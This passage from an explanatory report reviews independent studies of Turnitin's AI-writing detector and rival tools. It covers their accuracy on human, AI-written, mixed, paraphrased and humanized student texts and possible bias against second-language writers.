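Perkins and colleagues suggest that markers may have dismissed low scores as false positives or as a sign of acceptable, minor use of AI. The markers were using the AI score for the first time and were accustomed to Turnitin's similarity score, where a low percentage is normal and usually means nothing. The researchers recommend training, which seems sensible, but they did not test whether it helps.

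The study had no group of markers working without the software's scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped or how many of the 12 papers markers would have caught on their own. Being told about the test papers probably made the markers more suspicious than usual, which suggests that ordinary marking would catch fewer.

The markers also referred some papers by real students, but the researchers kept the number confidential. Even with the number, they could not have calculated a false positive rate, because nobody knew for certain which of the 963 real papers had been written without AI. The university treated a score as a reason to investigate. Before penalizing anyone, it could question the student in an oral exam, compare the paper with earlier work and drafts, and check whether the references existed.

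## Second-language, humanized and mixed writing: the studies of 2025 and 2026

The tests of 2023 and 2024 included little writing by students who learned English as a foreign language, and only Temple University tested mixed text. *Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of AI content detectors in academic contexts* (Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah, 2026) covered both. The three researchers, at Sultan Qaboos University in Oman, collected 192 texts of four kinds: essays by students of English as a foreign language, professional writing, AI text and mixed text. They submitted them all to Turnitin and Originality.ai, and used each detector's score to sort the texts into "human", "hybrid" (mixed) or "AI". Turnitin's scores put 61% of the texts in the right class, and Originality.ai's put 69%.

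### Why 61% is not a fall from 76%

Turnitin's 76% accuracy in the fourteen-tool comparison of 2023 is not directly comparable with this result, because that test had two classes and this one has three. If ChatGPT wrote an entire essay and Turnitin scores it as 60% AI-written, a teacher sees a strong warning. In a three-way test, the same score can put the essay in the mixed class, which counts as an error.

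Hadra and colleagues also report recall averaged over the three classes, 0.51 for Turnitin and 0.60 for Originality.ai, and recall on mixed text alone. They call their collection balanced. If that means 48 texts of each kind, the remaining figures follow by arithmetic:

| Share put in the right class | Turnitin | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Human text (estimate) | about 91% | about 96% |
| AI text (estimate) | about 31% | about 82% |
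| Mixed text (reported) | 31% | 2% |

The published figures are rounded, so the estimates could be off by several points, but they still show that the two detectors failed in different ways. Originality.ai was good at identifying human and AI texts but almost never gave a mixed text a score in the middle range, which made it nearly useless for that class. Turnitin did better on mixed text and much worse on AI text. Some of the seven in ten AI texts it misclassified were probably labeled mixed rather than human, because in earlier tests it often gave chatbot essays scores well short of 100%, which would count as mixed here.

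Turnitin shows an asterisk in place of low scores, which makes the mixed class harder to measure. A human essay with one wrongly highlighted sentence and an essay with one short AI paragraph can both show an asterisk. Researchers who count asterisks as human misclassify the lightly mixed essays, while those who count them as mixed misclassify some human ones. Turnitin's measured recall on mixed text and its error rate on human text therefore depend partly on how researchers classify asterisks. About one human text in eleven ended up in the wrong class, but that is not a false positive rate in Turnitin's sense, which counts only scores above 20%.

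Both detectors did worse on longer texts, although Turnitin says its detector is more accurate on them. Length may not be the cause. For example, the mixed texts, which were harder to classify, may also have been longer than the others. Both detectors also did worse on science than on the humanities, by 28 to 38 percentage points according to the website Arab World Books. That gap is larger than the one between the two detectors, so a university's mix of subjects could affect accuracy more than its choice of detector.

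The study appeared in February 2026, according to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), eight months before Turnitin's redesign.

### Second-language writers

The figure critics most often cite on bias is also 61%, but it is unrelated to the accuracy figure above. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors, not including Turnitin's, on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, and they were far more accurate on essays by American pupils.

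Writers often cite this figure when discussing Turnitin. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) opens with the TOEFL result and then turns to Vanderbilt University, which switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year and calculated that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers. This treats the company's upper limit as the actual rate and assumes that every paper was human-written. At the 0.51% that Turnitin measured for its second model, the number would still be about 380. Do concludes that false positive rates vary widely between tools and are worst for students who learned English later. The variation between tools is well supported, but the claim about these students does not follow for Turnitin, which Liang and colleagues did not test.

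A much larger test, which also left out Turnitin, shows how much the choice of detector matters. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used manuscripts by non-native speakers from a commercial editing service where one of the three researchers works. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on the manuscripts written between 2018 and 2022, nearly all before ChatGPT was released. Four detectors flagged at least 99.8% of these manuscripts, and four others flagged under 1%. The four that flagged nearly everything rely on simple measures of how predictable each word is, and reliance on such measures is the usual explanation for bias against second-language writers.

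Even a very high false positive rate is evidence of bias only if it differs between two groups of writers or two versions of the same text. Park and colleagues also tested each manuscript after a native speaker had edited it, and the same four detectors flagged at least 99.9% of the edited versions. These tools failed on academic prose whether or not it read like a native speaker's.

Few such comparisons exist for Turnitin. The company's own test found nearly equal false-positive rates for native speakers and learners, and the fourteen-tool study found no false positives from Turnitin on its nine translated texts. Hadra and colleagues compared student essays with professional writing and found a borderline difference in favour of the professionals for Originality.ai (p = 0.058). Their summary does not mention a difference for Turnitin.

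None of this suggests that Turnitin wrongly flags second-language students at a rate anywhere near 61%, but the independent tests are too small to rule out a modest gap between them and native speakers. If Turnitin wrongly flagged 1% of native speakers' essays and 3% of learners' essays, a study would need over 700 essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap of that size would matter to a university with thousands of international students.

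### Grammarly and other writing aids

Second-language students may also be flagged because of the software they use to correct their English. According to the University of Lethbridge's *Grad students in English Department publish article on AI and student writing*, Davide Pafumi and five co-authors began a study after noticing that detectors flagged text edited with Grammarly, a popular grammar checker. For the resulting paper, *'Scarlet Cloak and the Forest Adventure'* (February 2025), they took texts in several styles from before the chatbot era, revised them with Grammarly, two other writing aids (EditPad and Writefull) and two chatbots, and ran the results through Turnitin and GPTZero.

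Pafumi and colleagues concluded that ordinary writing aids can cause false positives, especially for non-native speakers. Yet text reworked by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, a much heavier intervention, went undetected fairly consistently, as did text revised with Writefull. The researchers also found that neither detector could reliably tell legitimate rewording from AI generation.

The conclusion about false positives may apply more to GPTZero than to Turnitin. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the article and a weak source, reports that the Grammarly-edited texts scored 0 to 11% on Turnitin and 0 to 33% on GPTZero. If those numbers are right, every Turnitin score was below the company's 20% cutoff, and a teacher today would see at most an asterisk. *SiBot*, an article by the makers of a rival detector, reports that Turnitin gave 0% to a human answer, 0% to a human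 answer that an AI had refined and 49% to an answer written by Google's Gemini. This fits the same pattern, but one text of each kind is too few to establish it.

A detector analyzes only the final wording of an edited text. Whether flagging that text should count as a false positive depends on the rules of the course. A student who uses a program to fix articles and verb endings has still written the essay, while one who accepts a rewrite of every sentence has arguably submitted mixed text.

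### Paraphrased and humanized text

Two studies from 2025 suggest that Turnitin has improved at detecting paraphrased AI text, its weakest point in the fourteen-tool study. In *The Robustness of AI-Classifiers in the Face of AI-Assisted Plagiarism*, Ibrahim, Al Otaibi and Sibai (2025), from two universities in Kuwait, tested only Turnitin, using writing by learners of English and unmodified, paraphrased and humanized AI text. They describe its accuracy on unmodified AI text as above average. Accuracy dropped slightly when a program had paraphrased the text and significantly when a humanizer had rewritten it.

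*AI vs AI (2025)* reports an even better result on paraphrasing. The researchers generated text with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity (an AI search service), then altered it in three ways: with Grammarly, with the paraphrasing program Quillbot, and by having a human expert edit 10% to 20% of it. Turnitin still gave the altered text AI scores of 100%. Quillbot lowered the scores of the other three detectors (ZeroGPT, GPTZero and Writer AI) more than Grammarly or the human edits did. These scores are all for text that began as AI output, so a program that labelled everything as AI-written would have matched Turnitin's result.

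The most likely reason for the improvement is Turnitin's second model. The detector gave every altered text a score of 100%. That is better than the company's own figures for that model would predict, which suggests that these texts were fairly easy to detect.

Humanized text is a different problem because humanizers are built to defeat detectors, and their makers can keep adjusting them until the scores fall. Ibrahim and colleagues' study was out by July 2025, a month before Turnitin added detection of humanized text, so their result applies to the detector without that feature. Bhrombhorn (2025), in *AI Writing AND AI Paraphrasing Detection in Turnitin*, a presentation on a Thai university library's website, explains that the feature works only in English and runs automatically wherever an institution has the AI detector switched on. Bhrombhorn describes "AI-bypassed" text as text with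 changed sentence structure or replaced words, which would also describe much paraphrased text.

No independent study appears to have tested Turnitin's feature against a commercial humanizer yet. The closest evidence concerns two rival detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model, rewrite each of 642 academic abstracts in three ways. Pangram missed 13% to 19% of the rewrites and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. The researchers then ran the rewrites through a humanizer, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed at least 96%.

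Before the abstracts were humanized, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of those that Gemini had only been asked to polish, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Karr and colleagues argue that students who openly use AI to improve their prose therefore run a greater risk than those who set out to cheat. However, they asked Gemini for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar and which some universities would forbid.

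These results don't directly apply to Turnitin because the texts averaged about 180 words, which is too short for it to score. But the sharp drop in performance of two well-known detectors, one of which had caught more than four in five of the rewrites, is a good reason to repeat the experiment on Turnitin with full-length essays.

### How well the score measures a mixed document

Lucky Atamhenwan, a Central Queensland University academic who founded an AI company, used 81 essays to test how closely Turnitin's score matches the real share of AI text, according to Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026). The essays ranged from wholly human to wholly AI-written, and the AI text came from ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini.

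Turnitin flagged none of the human essays. Its scores were often too high when AI had written 15% to 40% of the text, possibly because it flagged human sentences next to AI ones. Scores were consistently too low when AI had written 70% to 100%, which fits Turnitin's policy of letting some AI text pass.

Hidden scores may also explain some of the overestimates. If an essay is 15% AI-written, any positive number shown must be too high. An underestimate would appear as an asterisk or a zero.

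In another comparison, researchers gave Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram 40 papers that combined human-written sections with sections by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The AI share averaged 46%. Turnitin showed a percentage for 33 papers, averaging 34%, and an asterisk for the other seven. Counting those seven at anywhere from 1% to 19% would lower the average to between 28% and 31%. Pangram's average was 45.5%, very close to the actual 46%.

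The researchers then prompted GPT-4o to make the AI sections read more like a student's work. Turnitin's average score barely changed, at 35% for the 34 papers that received a numerical score. The test provides little evidence about programs built specifically to disguise AI writing.

Atamhenwan told Times Higher Education that universities should design assessments that do not need detectors. Until then, he would treat a score above 60% as one important indicator among several. None of the 40 mixed papers scored above 60%, which is consistent with that threshold, though one of the disguised versions reached 70%.

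Turnitin's vice-president for AI, Josh Johnston, replied that the scores "move in the right direction", because papers with more AI writing receive higher ones. He added that the study used a small set of artificially mixed documents and that real student papers might give different results. The second point is fair, because students don't usually paste in AI text to reach a set percentage, and they may rework it until no clear boundary remains between it and their own writing.

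The first point is a weaker defence. Scores that rise with the amount of AI text let a teacher rank papers, but a misconduct case concerns one student's score. If that score is 35%, the teacher can't tell whether the student used AI for a quarter of the paper or for half of it, and many course rules depend on that difference.

### Papers that Turnitin missed completely

In the four-detector comparison, Turnitin's scores did not rise with the amount of AI text. Besides the mixed papers, the researchers tested 40 papers written entirely by OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a long report with references. Turnitin gave 21 a score of zero and the other 19 an asterisk. A teacher would have seen no flag on any of the 40, while most of the half-AI papers scored 20% or more.

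| Average AI score | Written entirely by Deep Research | About half written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | under 10% | 28–31% |
| GPTZero | 14% | 22% |
| Copyleaks | 14% | 23% |
| Pangram | 86% | 46% |

(Turnitin's averages allow for the hidden scores.)

This is Turnitin's worst result on unmodified AI text in any of these tests. The papers could be detected, since Pangram gave them an average of 86%. The researchers suggest that Deep Research was more advanced than the model behind the mixed papers. Its reports may also stay closer to the wording of their human-written sources, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The 40 papers came from one tool and may resemble each other, so they are weaker evidence than 40 papers from different systems would be.

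The same researchers used 40 graduate theses written before ChatGPT as their human texts. Turnitin gave 37 of them a zero and three an asterisk, so none counted as a false positive. That rules out a false positive rate above about 7%. In these two sets, Turnitin often gave the same output for a thesis by a person as for a paper by Deep Research.

Both Deep Research and Turnitin have changed since then, and there is very little evidence on how the detector handles the chatbots that students use in late 2026. *Evaluating AI Detectors on AI-Generated and Human-Written Academic Texts*, a Swiss student project, included two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT-5.5, but it compared only one student paper from 2024 with one version by each model, too small a sample to estimate an error rate.
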